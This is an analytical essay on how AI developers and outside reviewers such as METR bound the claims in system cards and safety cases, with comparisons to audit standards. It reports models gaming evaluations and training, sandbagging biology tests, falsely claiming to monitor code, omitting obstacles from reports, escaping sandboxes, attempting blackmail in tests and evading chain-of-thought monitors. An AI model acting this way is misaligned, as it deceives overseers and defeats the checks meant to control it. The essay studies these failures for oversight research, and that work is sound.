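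One missing answer out of 16 would hardly change anyone's view of Opus 4.6, but it shows how a reviewer can repeat an error from the material it reviews. METR wrote in its March review that all five employees had changed their answers. It learned otherwise only because it kept asking about the survey.

METR also questioned how Anthropic got from the survey to its conclusion. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, but was unsure this was enough to show that the risk was low. AI systems might run every experiment while people still chose the direction of research, and that alone could speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

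METR agreed with the conclusion anyway because of its own evaluations and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. It also counted some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence in the company's favour, but needed the outside evidence to reach "very low".

METR wrote two versions of the review, as it had for the sabotage report. It removed the complaint about the miscount from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It recommended that readers use the original.

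### When METR wrote its own argument

Instead of reviewing a developer's case, an outside assessor can write its own. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, which assesses the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) wrote that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the systems monitoring them. An assessor that works this way has to supply both the argument and the conclusion, so it can't agree with one and reject the other.

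METR resumed its reviews with Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* probably refers to this review.

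In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research with much greater access. It concluded that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. The concern raised in May, that AI could speed up research well before it automated all of it, had become a practical question. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's accompanying investigation found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review, saying that, on her reading, the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

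METR freely published its broad conclusions about risk from that investigation in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep back information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Unlike readers of the May review, who could see why METR disagreed with the company's reasoning, readers of this assessment have METR's conclusion without much of the argument for it. They have to trust METR's judgement much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

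### Three reviewers and two reasons

A panel of reviewers can support a conclusion while rejecting every reason for it. Suppose three people review the case for releasing M. They all accept D, that the tests reflect how M behaves in use, and agree that either A or B would then be enough to show that the risk is low.

| Reviewer | A: M lacks the ability | B: M has no harmful aims | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
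| Ruth | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Omar | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Jane | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Majority | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

None of the three reviewers has made a logical mistake, but by majority vote they have rejected A, rejected B, and accepted a conclusion that requires at least one of them to be true.

A court can uphold a law even when most of its judges reject each argument for it. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let residents of Washington, DC, use the federal courts in disputes with citizens of the states. Three justices upheld it on one constitutional ground, two upheld it on another, and four rejected both. The law survived by five votes to four, although six justices rejected the first ground and seven rejected the second.

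The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They showed that no procedure for combining people's judgements on connected propositions, such as A, B and "A or B", can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements while meeting three conditions. The procedure must work for any set of opinions in which each person is consistent, give everyone equal weight, and decide every proposition by the same rule, using only people's judgements on that proposition.

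A safety panel has to compromise, and its choice affects how often it approves a dangerous model. It can vote on A and B separately and derive the conclusion from the results, or it can vote only on the conclusion. Suppose M is dangerous, so A and B are both false, and each reviewer has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each claim. The panel would clear M about 20 per cent of the time if it voted on the claims separately, and about 30 per cent of the time if it voted only on the conclusion.

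Now suppose that A is true and B is false, so the model is harmless, and that reviewers are wrong about each claim 20 per cent of the time. The panel would clear the model 91 per cent of the time if it voted on the claims separately, and 93 per cent of the time if it voted on the conclusion. On these invented figures, voting on the claims makes the panel slightly less likely to clear a harmless model but considerably less likely to clear a dangerous one.

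A panel could also decline to give a collective view on either A or B. Whether this is honest depends on what "rejects" means. If most reviewers believe that A is false and most believe that B is false, the panel can't consistently combine those majority views with the conclusion. If they mean only that nobody has shown either one to be true, there is no contradiction. A doctor can be confident that a patient has one of two infections without being confident which.

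Even then, reporting only that "the panel finds the risk low" would hide a lot from readers. Suppose a reader trusts the three reviewers equally and treats the share of votes for a claim as its probability. A and B would each have a one-in-three chance of being true, and the chance that at least one is true would be between one in three and two in three, depending on how much they overlap. The two-to-one vote for the conclusion matches only the top of that range, so the panel should also publish its votes on the reasons.

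### Agreeing without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that it is common and often valuable for people to agree on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons for it. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people may all want to protect endangered species, though some care about the species themselves, others about stable ecosystems, and others about potential medicines. Judges likewise decide cases together while disagreeing about the purpose of the law. This saves time, and nobody has to give up a deeply held principle to reach a decision.

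METR and Anthropic have done something similar, except that they disagree mostly about evidence and inference, not deep principles. This makes their agreement easier to reach but less useful. If people with different philosophies agree to protect a wetland, they have settled what to do, which may be all they needed. The risk from a model doesn't depend on whether two organisations agree about it, so their agreement is useful only as evidence about that risk.

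Agreement on a conclusion may be weak evidence for it when reviewers disagree about the reasons. Two people can reach the same answer because each made a different mistake, or because both started from the view that today's models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In the three-person panel, the disagreement over reasons is a warning, because two of the three informed people rejected A and two rejected B.

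Reviewers with separate grounds for a conclusion can give readers more assurance than reviewers who approve the same argument. If METR had relied on Anthropic's survey and the survey was misleading, both would have been wrong. METR's own evaluations and the public record could be right even if the survey was worthless. Suppose Anthropic's argument has a 30 per cent chance of failing and METR's has a 20 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is only 6 per cent.

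But in May, METR had rejected the company's argument as inadequate. A reader persuaded by its criticisms might put the chance that Anthropic's argument fails at 90 per cent. The chance that both arguments fail would then be 18 per cent, barely lower than the chance that METR's fails alone. METR's agreement gives the reader a good second reason to accept the conclusion only if they still give Anthropic's argument some weight. It's a mistake to count a developer and its reviewer as two independent supporters of a conclusion when the reviewer has explained why the developer's argument fails.

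The grounds must also actually be separate. METR gets much of its information from Anthropic, which is how the miscounted survey answer got into its March review. Its evaluations also share a weakness with Anthropic's, since a model that recognises one organisation's tests may recognise the other's. Public deployment, by contrast, provides evidence about M's kind of problem without relying on D, because evidence from real use doesn't require an argument that a test resembles real use. Users could still miss subtle sabotage, but that is a different weakness from the one that worried METR about the alignment assessment.

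Anthropic needs this kind of independence within its own arguments too. In its August report, Anthropic claims that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models covered. Two of the four supporting subclaims conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two conclude only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger claim, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason.

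Separate grounds may also apply to only one model. When a reviewer endorses an argument, the developer can try to reuse it for the next model and check whether each step still holds. The months of uneventful use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6 can't be reused this way. METR noted that its May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no record of its public use, so it may have to rely mostly on the argument METR found inadequate.

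## How do today's system cards limit their claims?

Developers now limit many of the claims in their system cards, but usually in passing, and they seldom explain whether the conclusion would hold without those claims. They explained even less in 2025. A public dispute over Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 shows how much readers had to guess.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

A pseudonymous critic asked whether a deceptive model would have led to the same card. Anthropic had run its tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If a company keeps training until a model passes, the released model will pass whatever the model's aims are. The critic described two kinds of bad model that could pass. One would recognise the tests and behave well until release. The other would have learned the test cases as special exceptions and would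 still misbehave in untested situations.

In Assurance 2.0's terms, the results would be weak evidence, because they would be about as likely with a deceptive model as with a harmless one. The critic doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive, but based this less on the card than on experience of using the model and a guess that Anthropic had seen more reassuring evidence than it had published.

One complaint was that Apollo Research, an outside tester, hadn't tested the released model. Apollo had examined an early snapshot and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often, though Anthropic expected the released version to do better. Another complaint was that Anthropic had measured evaluation awareness in only one of its evaluations, by counting how often the model remarked that a scenario seemed unreal.

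Two people who had worked on the card replied. One shared the worry about deception but thought the evidence was better than the critic allowed, because Anthropic had also tested earlier snapshots and similar models, and any deception would probably have shown up at some point.

The other co-author replied that the alignment assessment was not a safety case, and that Opus 4 wasn't aligned enough for Anthropic to base one mostly on alignment. A safety case would have rested mainly on Opus 4 being unable to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried its hardest or someone with basic technical training misused it. The co-author directed readers looking for that argument to section 7 of the card, not section 4.

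In the terms of model M, the critic attacked B (no harmful aims) and D (the tests reflect real use), while the co-author relied on A (no ability). But A also depends on D, since a model can hold back on tests of its abilities. The co-author answered that developers can train a model on examples of the dangerous task and see whether it still fails, which makes holding back much harder. The co-author also thought that Opus 4 couldn't fake good behaviour without leaving signs in its written reasoning. METR later thought Anthropic was overconfident on this point.

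The co-author also edited the reply. It had originally stated on the company's behalf that "we believe" Opus 4 is safe to release because its capabilities are insufficient. The edited version dropped that conclusion and gave one employee's opinion of what the main inputs to a safety case would be, with a note that others at Anthropic might disagree.

Anthropic could have prevented much of this confusion with two sentences at the start of section 4, if they were true:

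> This section reports what we found when we looked for harmful aims. We based our decision to release the model on the limits to its abilities described in section 7, not on these findings.

Readers would have learned that the reassuring findings didn't support the release decision and that the alarming ones, such as the model's attempts at blackmail in tests, didn't by themselves undermine it. The critic could have gone straight to the objection that mattered most to that decision, which was that the model might have held back on the tests in section 7.

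A scope statement wouldn't have satisfied everyone. The co-author said the team wanted readers to see what worried the team and decide whether to worry too. Another commenter replied that if the tests weren't meant to demonstrate safety, Anthropic should explain how it would get tests that were, given how quickly it expected models to improve.

Some of the critic's complaints no longer apply. In the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic states that none of its alignment evaluations used the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenarios as training. This makes the model less likely to have learned the test cases. Outside testing is also more common. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three organisations that tested that model before its release in November, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

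### Disclaimers in the Opus 4.8 card

In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says it may analyse a capability threshold in less detail if a model has passed it but safeguards keep the risk low, because the question is then "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk". One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, CB-1, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.

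This is reasonable, but it makes the claim that the safeguards work more important. The risk of misuse is low if the model can't help an attacker or if the safeguards would stop it from helping. If a company assumes the model can help, mistakes in its capability tests can no longer undermine its conclusion, which then depends entirely on the safeguards. Anthropic admits that it is hard to be confident whether a model has passed CB-1, and it applies the safeguards anyway. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and payments to outsiders who find ways round them. Anthropic refers readers to its February risk report for more of its reasons for thinking the safeguards are sufficient. That report therefore deserves more of a sceptical reader's time than the card's virology scores.

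Anthropic disclaims one biology test by name. The test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers more capable, succeeded for none. This result seems to contradict the conclusion that Opus 4.8 is no more dangerous than Mythos Preview. Anthropic explains that the grading script had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview for a reasonable approach, and adds in brackets that it doesn't rely on this test for decisions about thresholds.

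Readers need statements like that one, which identifies the test, explains what is wrong with it and makes clear that the decision doesn't depend on it. But it comes ten pages after the results, next to a score that Anthropic had to explain away. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have disclaimed the test if Opus 4.8 had scored zero.

The other biology task on which Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview was ranking a whole set of RNA sequences by how well they would work, and the result raises a similar problem. Anthropic then added an analysis of only the top 5 per cent, on which Opus 4.8 did much worse. Anthropic had a good reason to add it, because a laboratory would develop only the most promising sequences. But a measure that a company chooses after seeing an awkward result is weaker evidence than one it chose beforehand.

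Anthropic is more careful about novel weapons, which are covered by a higher threshold called CB-2. It relied on the fuller testing of Mythos Preview and argued that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than that model, without running trials with human experts on Opus 4.8. It thinks the published evidence is enough for this "(uncertain)" conclusion, and mentions that early results from unpublished tests made it somewhat more confident. Readers can therefore see that the conclusion doesn't depend on the unpublished tests.

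Anthropic limits its claim even more clearly in the section on automating AI research. Its threshold has two criteria: whether a model could replace its researchers, and whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. On the first, Anthropic gives five examples of failures from a sample of about 5,600 working sessions. In one, the model repeatedly claimed to be watching over code changes when nothing was watching them. Anthropic then acknowledges that this analysis addresses only the first criterion, so it "does not fully establish" that the threshold remains uncrossed. A model with obvious weaknesses might still speed up research dramatically.

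Anthropic stopped reporting the results of its automated tests of AI research ability. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of these tests, and Anthropic said that its conclusions no longer depended on them. Omitting the results shortens the system card and prevents readers from mistaking them for support. But outsiders can't check whether the tests still show anything, as they could have if Anthropic had published the scores without vouching for them.

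### Claude's review of the assessment

Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos Preview, which could direct other AI agents, review a near-final draft of the Opus 4.8 alignment assessment. The reviewer had access to many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which contained the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with those discussions and identify material misrepresentations, omitted concerns that were important, and other serious shortcomings. Anthropic also asked for a short opinion that it could publish.

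The prompt set limits on disclosure because Anthropic didn't want to publish competitively sensitive information, draw attention to methods of misuse, or make claims it hadn't "substantiated to the point of being able to stand behind them relatively confidently". The last limit is close to a policy of vouching for everything in the section. It keeps out careless assertions, but it may also keep out a worry that several researchers share and nobody has had time to investigate. Anthropic could publish such a worry honestly by marking it as unchecked.

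The reviewer called the draft "broadly accurate and candid", and reported no false statements and no evidence of omissions in bad faith. It also identified three shortcomings:

- Anthropic had concluded that the model's speculation about how graders would score it had not affected its outward behaviour. The reviewer thought the draft should acknowledge more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training only to get good scores.
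- The model sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. Some evidence from inside the model suggested that it knew it was taking a shortcut. The draft discussed these findings in separate places without clearly connecting them.
- The reviewer recommended that the authors confirm that a claim about late training transcripts was based on the version they were releasing.

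Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. It didn't reply to the other two points individually, though it may have dealt with them in the final draft.

The first shortcoming matters most because it concerns the step from evidence to conclusion. In roughly one training episode in a thousand, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 guessing at what would please a grader, even where this had little to do with the task itself. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training, but saw no increase in bad behaviour. If no test was designed to catch a model that behaves well to get a good score, good behaviour on the other tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

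The review is mainly evidence of whether the draft faithfully reflected what Anthropic's staff believed. Suppose every researcher wrongly believed that the model had no hidden aims. A draft that repeated their view would match the internal discussions, and a reviewer comparing the two would find nothing to correct. In M's case, a favourable review could support the claim that the developer had reported its work on B honestly, but it would do little to show that B was true.

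Fidelity is still worth checking, because outsiders rarely see a company's internal discussions. In the Opus 4 dispute, the first co-author suggested that neutral experts might one day read Anthropic's internal documents and endorse its qualitative conclusions. The model's review is a similar check that takes less effort, but the model is not a neutral reviewer.

Anthropic also found that Claude, as the reviewer, tended to copy itself. Without special instructions, Claude found information about its review for the earlier Opus 4.7 card and produced a very similar one. Anthropic asked it not to read or anchor on discussion of earlier reviews, and told it which places to be careful about. These instructions probably helped, but they relied on Claude following them. Readers might otherwise have taken similar reviews in successive cards as two separate confirmations.

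A 2026 critique of the Opus 4.8 card objects that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The problem extends beyond the final review, because Anthropic also used Opus 4.7 to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and judge how surprising or concerning each summary was. Researchers read the summaries and related transcripts, but a blind spot shared by both models could have affected what the researchers saw.

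Shared training matters less when the reviewer checks whether a paragraph matches a Slack discussion, which is mostly a comparison of two texts, than when it decides whether the discussion missed something. The second task needs much better judgement, and a blind spot shared with the other models would do more damage. This makes the reviewer's criticisms more useful than its praise. Anyone at Anthropic can check whether a training-gaming test exists, whichever model raised the question, but readers have little way to tell how much to trust the verdict "broadly accurate".

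Anthropic has since extended the practice to risk reports, and included a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in the August one.

### Do the tests measure what they seem to measure?

The same critique raises the issue of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A vocabulary quiz, for example, might be a poor test of intelligence even if it were marked perfectly. The critique argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, partly because of the shared family of evaluators, but it doesn't argue that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Its other two objections are that reading a model's chain of thought misses reasoning the model never writes down, and that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness.

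The card contains some support for both. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested unwritten reasoning about graders in a small but "nonnegligible" fraction of training episodes, although Anthropic also found that the model's written reasoning was a very good guide to what it did next. The model also very consistently judged records of real internal use to be more realistic than records of evaluations, except in one narrow group of tests. A model that can make this distinction when asked could also make it during a test.

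Anthropic tried to measure how much this affected behaviour by suppressing some of the model's internal representations of being in a test. The effects were only moderate. This is direct evidence about D, and much better than counting the model's remarks, as Anthropic had done for Opus 4. It still depends on the researchers having found the right representations, because any awareness they didn't suppress could still have affected the model's behaviour.

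Test awareness has since become a bigger problem. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a model with interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to review transcripts from its automated audits. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the audited model's awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

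cheema credits Anthropic with a real effort to measure awareness but complains that the Mythos 5.2 card contains hardly any estimate of its effect, either in size or in direction. The direction isn't obvious. A model that suspects a test might behave better to impress its examiners, or it might behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In the first case the audit makes the model look safer than it is, and in the second it makes the model look more dangerous.

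Suppose the audit finds bad behaviour in 1 per cent of all transcripts, and the model never misbehaves when awareness of the test is affecting its choices. The rate in the other 57 per cent of transcripts is then about 1.75 per cent. If suspicion arises at random, we should expect that rate in real use too, so the audit's figure is fairly close. But if the model becomes suspicious mainly when the stakes are high, the audit may have almost no transcripts where the model faces the most dangerous situations without suspecting a test, and the true rate in those situations could be almost anything.

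Other results for Mythos 5.2 are encouraging. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, and tested the model there in more than 1,800 scenarios. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

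The published figures suggest that the improvement is not only due to models getting better at recognising tests, which is the explanation the critic of Opus 4 would raise. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had similar awareness scores, 36 and 35 per cent, but Opus 5.5 broke out in 3.3 per cent of sandbox scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the awareness scores come from the audits and not from the sandbox scenarios.

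### The newest cards from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

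That is an admission of doubt about D, which M's case depended on. Besides tests, Anthropic draws on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. Some of this evidence comes from real work, so it doesn't depend on D.

Anthropic comes closest to a bounded statement in its update on alignment risk, which explains how the new model affects the numbered claims in the August risk report. thezvi summarises the result in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The new model is better at acting covertly, but Anthropic does not think the improvement is enough to invalidate claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The model's greater capabilities weaken subclaims 3.4 and 4.4, and therefore claims 3 and 4. The other five claims are unchanged. Anthropic accepts the weakening because it considers the affected conclusions overdetermined,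 meaning that it had more support for them than it needed.

This tells readers which claims have changed and why the conclusion is supposed to still hold. Whether it does depends on how much more support it had than it needed. Claim 3 in the August report is that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic based one of its four subclaims, 3.4, on the alignment assessment. It based the other three on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad models, and the details of how it trained the models in question.

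Suppose, for illustration, that a subclaim with the word "unlikely" has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and one with "somewhat unlikely" has a 40 per cent chance. Claim 3 has two of each. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are wrong is about 0.6 per cent. Doubling 3.4's chance of being wrong raises this to about 1.3 per cent, and deleting 3.4 raises it to about 3.2 per cent. "Very unlikely" would still be a fair description, so the conclusion would be overdetermined if the subclaims are independent.

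In August, Anthropic had also listed four limitations of its misalignment analysis. Two were that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent, than it believed. By November, measurements of both had risen. Anthropic had not withdrawn any claim by stating these limitations, and in its November update it still concluded that the risk is low. Such limitations would be more useful if Anthropic stated how far each measurement could rise before the conclusion had to change.

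The Mythos 5.2 card is less convincing on AI research, where the uncertainty affects the claim its argument depends on. Anthropic concluded that using the model internally speeds up its research progress by less than the twofold threshold in its policy. Its best estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. thezvi points out that when Anthropic refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. On those figures the conclusion is more likely to be true than false, but the company can't rule out that it has crossed the threshold.

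The day after the release, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold after all. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the policy applies where the company will "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. But someone who read only the card's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 would have been misled about how close the company was to the threshold, and thezvi thinks the model had already met it.

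According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and that both were initially less resistant to jailbreaks. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

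Evaluation awareness matters less to a finding that a model has crossed a threshold than to a finding that it hasn't, because a model can deliberately fail a test it could pass but can't pass a hard test without the ability. OpenAI's finding that its models crossed a threshold in cybersecurity is therefore fairly safe from this problem, but its decision not to place them at Critical for biology is not. thezvi doubts that they belong at Critical but isn't confident, and worries that they may have deliberately underperformed on the biology tests.

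When a developer accepts that its model is dangerous, it has to rely on its safeguards. OpenAI describes the safeguards for GPT-6.2 as its strongest yet. But one way to catch a misbehaving model is to monitor its chain of thought, so a model that is better at evading this monitoring weakens a safeguard the safety case depends on. thezvi reports that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose its value where it matters.

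| Card | What the developer concludes | What it disclaims or reports as a weakness | Does the conclusion depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | Risk from misalignment is low | Two subclaims are weaker, and the model often suspects a test | Partly; Anthropic thinks it has enough other support |
| Mythos 5.2 | Using the model doesn't double the pace of research | The confidence interval includes 2 | Yes |
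| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Astra shows more evaluation awareness | Hardly, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | The strongest safeguards yet are in place | Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better in some tests | Yes, so far as safety relies on that monitoring |

### Conclusions borrowed from earlier models

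Anthropic publishes cards so often that it now argues mostly by comparing new models with earlier ones. It judged Opus 4.8 against Mythos Preview. In June, it described Mythos 5's behaviour in testing as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In July, it reasoned that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

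A comparison saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over. It can also go out of date without anyone editing it. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in the card for Opus 5.5, citing the August risk report. Someone who reads only the July card will still find "very low" and can't tell that the company's rating has changed.

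thezvi likes the claim-by-claim format of the Mythos 5.2 update, but fears that old arguments will stay in use for too long because each new model is only slightly more worrying than the last, even though the small changes can add up. In the biology tests, graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the new model still didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, partly because it kept making errors of scientific judgement. thezvi agrees, but asks what result would have made Anthropic conclude the opposite.

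## How do other professions vouch for a whole without vouching for every part?

Accountants, scientists and engineers often sign documents that other people partly wrote. Their professions have developed standard wording for this, so readers who know it can tell what a signature covers. In each case it helps to know who vouches, what they vouch for, what they leave out, and how much work they must do before signing.

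### An opinion on the accounts as a whole

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm audits them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 3101*, a satisfied auditor gives an unqualified opinion, which means that the accounts, taken as a whole, present the company's finances fairly "in all material respects". The firm signs and dates the report containing this opinion.

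An audit opinion doesn't vouch for every figure in the accounts, which remain the managers' responsibility. Auditors examine evidence "on a test basis", checking samples rather than every invoice, and they offer reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty. They also tolerate errors too small to matter. A common rule of thumb puts the limit at 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. If a company makes $100 million before tax, an error of $1 million in the value of its stock wouldn't normally stop the auditor from signing. Six such errors in the same direction would, because auditors have to add up the errors they find, and the total would exceed the $5 million limit.

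The firm must also describe any critical audit matters. These are issues involving material figures or disclosures that called for especially difficult judgement and that the firm raised, or should have raised, with the company's audit committee. An example is the value of a business the company has bought, which depends on forecasts of that business's sales. The firm explains why the matter was difficult, how it dealt with it and which figures it affects. PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one critical audit matter. The firm must also keep records that let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand how it chose these matters, as PCAOB explains in its guidance.

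An audit firm has to state in its report that it is not "providing separate opinions" on critical audit matters, but the PCAOB bans any wording that could seem to disclaim or minimise the firm's responsibility for them. If one of these matters is a valuation, the firm still has to judge it, though only as precisely as the accounts as a whole require. If the valuation is badly wrong, the firm's opinion on the accounts is wrong too.

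A critical audit matter is therefore more like claim D in M's case (the tests reflect real use) than claim B (no harmful aims). M's developer can't leave D out, but it could treat D as auditors treat a difficult valuation, by naming it as the hardest judgement in the case, explaining how it dealt with that judgement, and still vouching for D.

Many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its equivalent rule, *International Standard on Auditing 701*, calls these issues key audit matters and also rules out separate opinions on them. IAASB (2025) made narrow amendments to this standard and several related ones as part of changing its definition of a listed company.

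Auditors can leave a key audit matter out of the report if the law forbids disclosure or, in "extremely rare circumstances", if publishing it would do more harm than good. The second exception doesn't apply if the company has already made the information public. AI companies withhold far more, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence about the pace of its research.

### When the auditor can't give a clean opinion

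Auditors have three other opinions for accounts they can't fully support. Which one they give depends partly on whether a problem is pervasive, meaning roughly that it affects the accounts generally and not just a few lines. The table shows how these opinions might translate to M.

| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | Nearest equivalent for M |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material error | The developer vouches for the top claim, and can leave out B if A and D are enough |
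| Qualified | A material error or gap in the evidence affects only part of the accounts | The developer vouches for the top claim except for one use of M |
| Adverse | Material errors are pervasive | The developer concludes that the risk is not low |
| Disclaimer of opinion | The auditor can't get enough evidence, and the possible errors are material and pervasive | The developer can't vouch for D, so it gives no verdict |

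An auditor can't avoid a qualified opinion by listing the problem as a key audit matter. The auditor has to describe the problem in a separate section that explains the qualification, where readers are more likely to notice it. Under the same rule, M's developer couldn't list an unresolved doubt about D among the difficulties and still conclude "low risk".

International rules also bar an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole from vouching for one part, such as the cash balance, in the same report. Nor can the auditor normally list key audit matters in that report. Confident statements about the parts could make the accounts look more reliable than they are. A system card creates the same danger if it contains hundreds of careful findings but doesn't adequately support its verdict.

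### Using another firm's work

Local firms often audit the foreign subsidiaries of large companies. Under the international standard on group audits, the main audit firm directs and reviews this work and takes sole responsibility for the opinion. It doesn't mention the local firms in its report unless the law requires it.

Under American rules, the main firm can instead divide responsibility with another firm if it discloses this and reports how much of the company the other firm audited, for example as a percentage of revenue. If it names other firms in its report without dividing responsibility, it must state that it is responsible for their work and has done enough work to justify taking that responsibility.

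Suppose a contractor ran M's 200 sabotage tasks. The developer could check the work and vouch for the score, or, if the contractor agrees, tell readers that the contractor vouches for it. B is more difficult because when auditors divide responsibility, someone still vouches for every part of the accounts, but when M's developer leaves out B, perhaps nobody vouches for it.

Accountants also offer a cheaper service called a review, which gives only limited assurance. They mostly question managers and look for odd patterns in the figures, then report that nothing they saw suggested a material error. METR's lightweight October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument was closer to this kind of review than to an audit. METR had to explain this to readers because there was no agreed term for it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance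 for AI audits.

### Standards and materiality

An audit opinion can be short because detailed standards define its terms. The PCAOB inspects audits and can punish firms that break its rules. Brundage and colleagues write that standards for outside assessment of frontier AI are only beginning to emerge, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

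Outside reviewers had no settled standards to apply when they examined a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims by deceiving people). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes gaps that are important given the rigour a deployment decision demands, and attributes them to the state of the field, not to Google DeepMind in particular. That is probably fair, but it leaves readers unsure whether the safety case failed. An auditor who found important gaps in a company's accounts couldn't excuse them on the grounds that other companies' accounts were no better.

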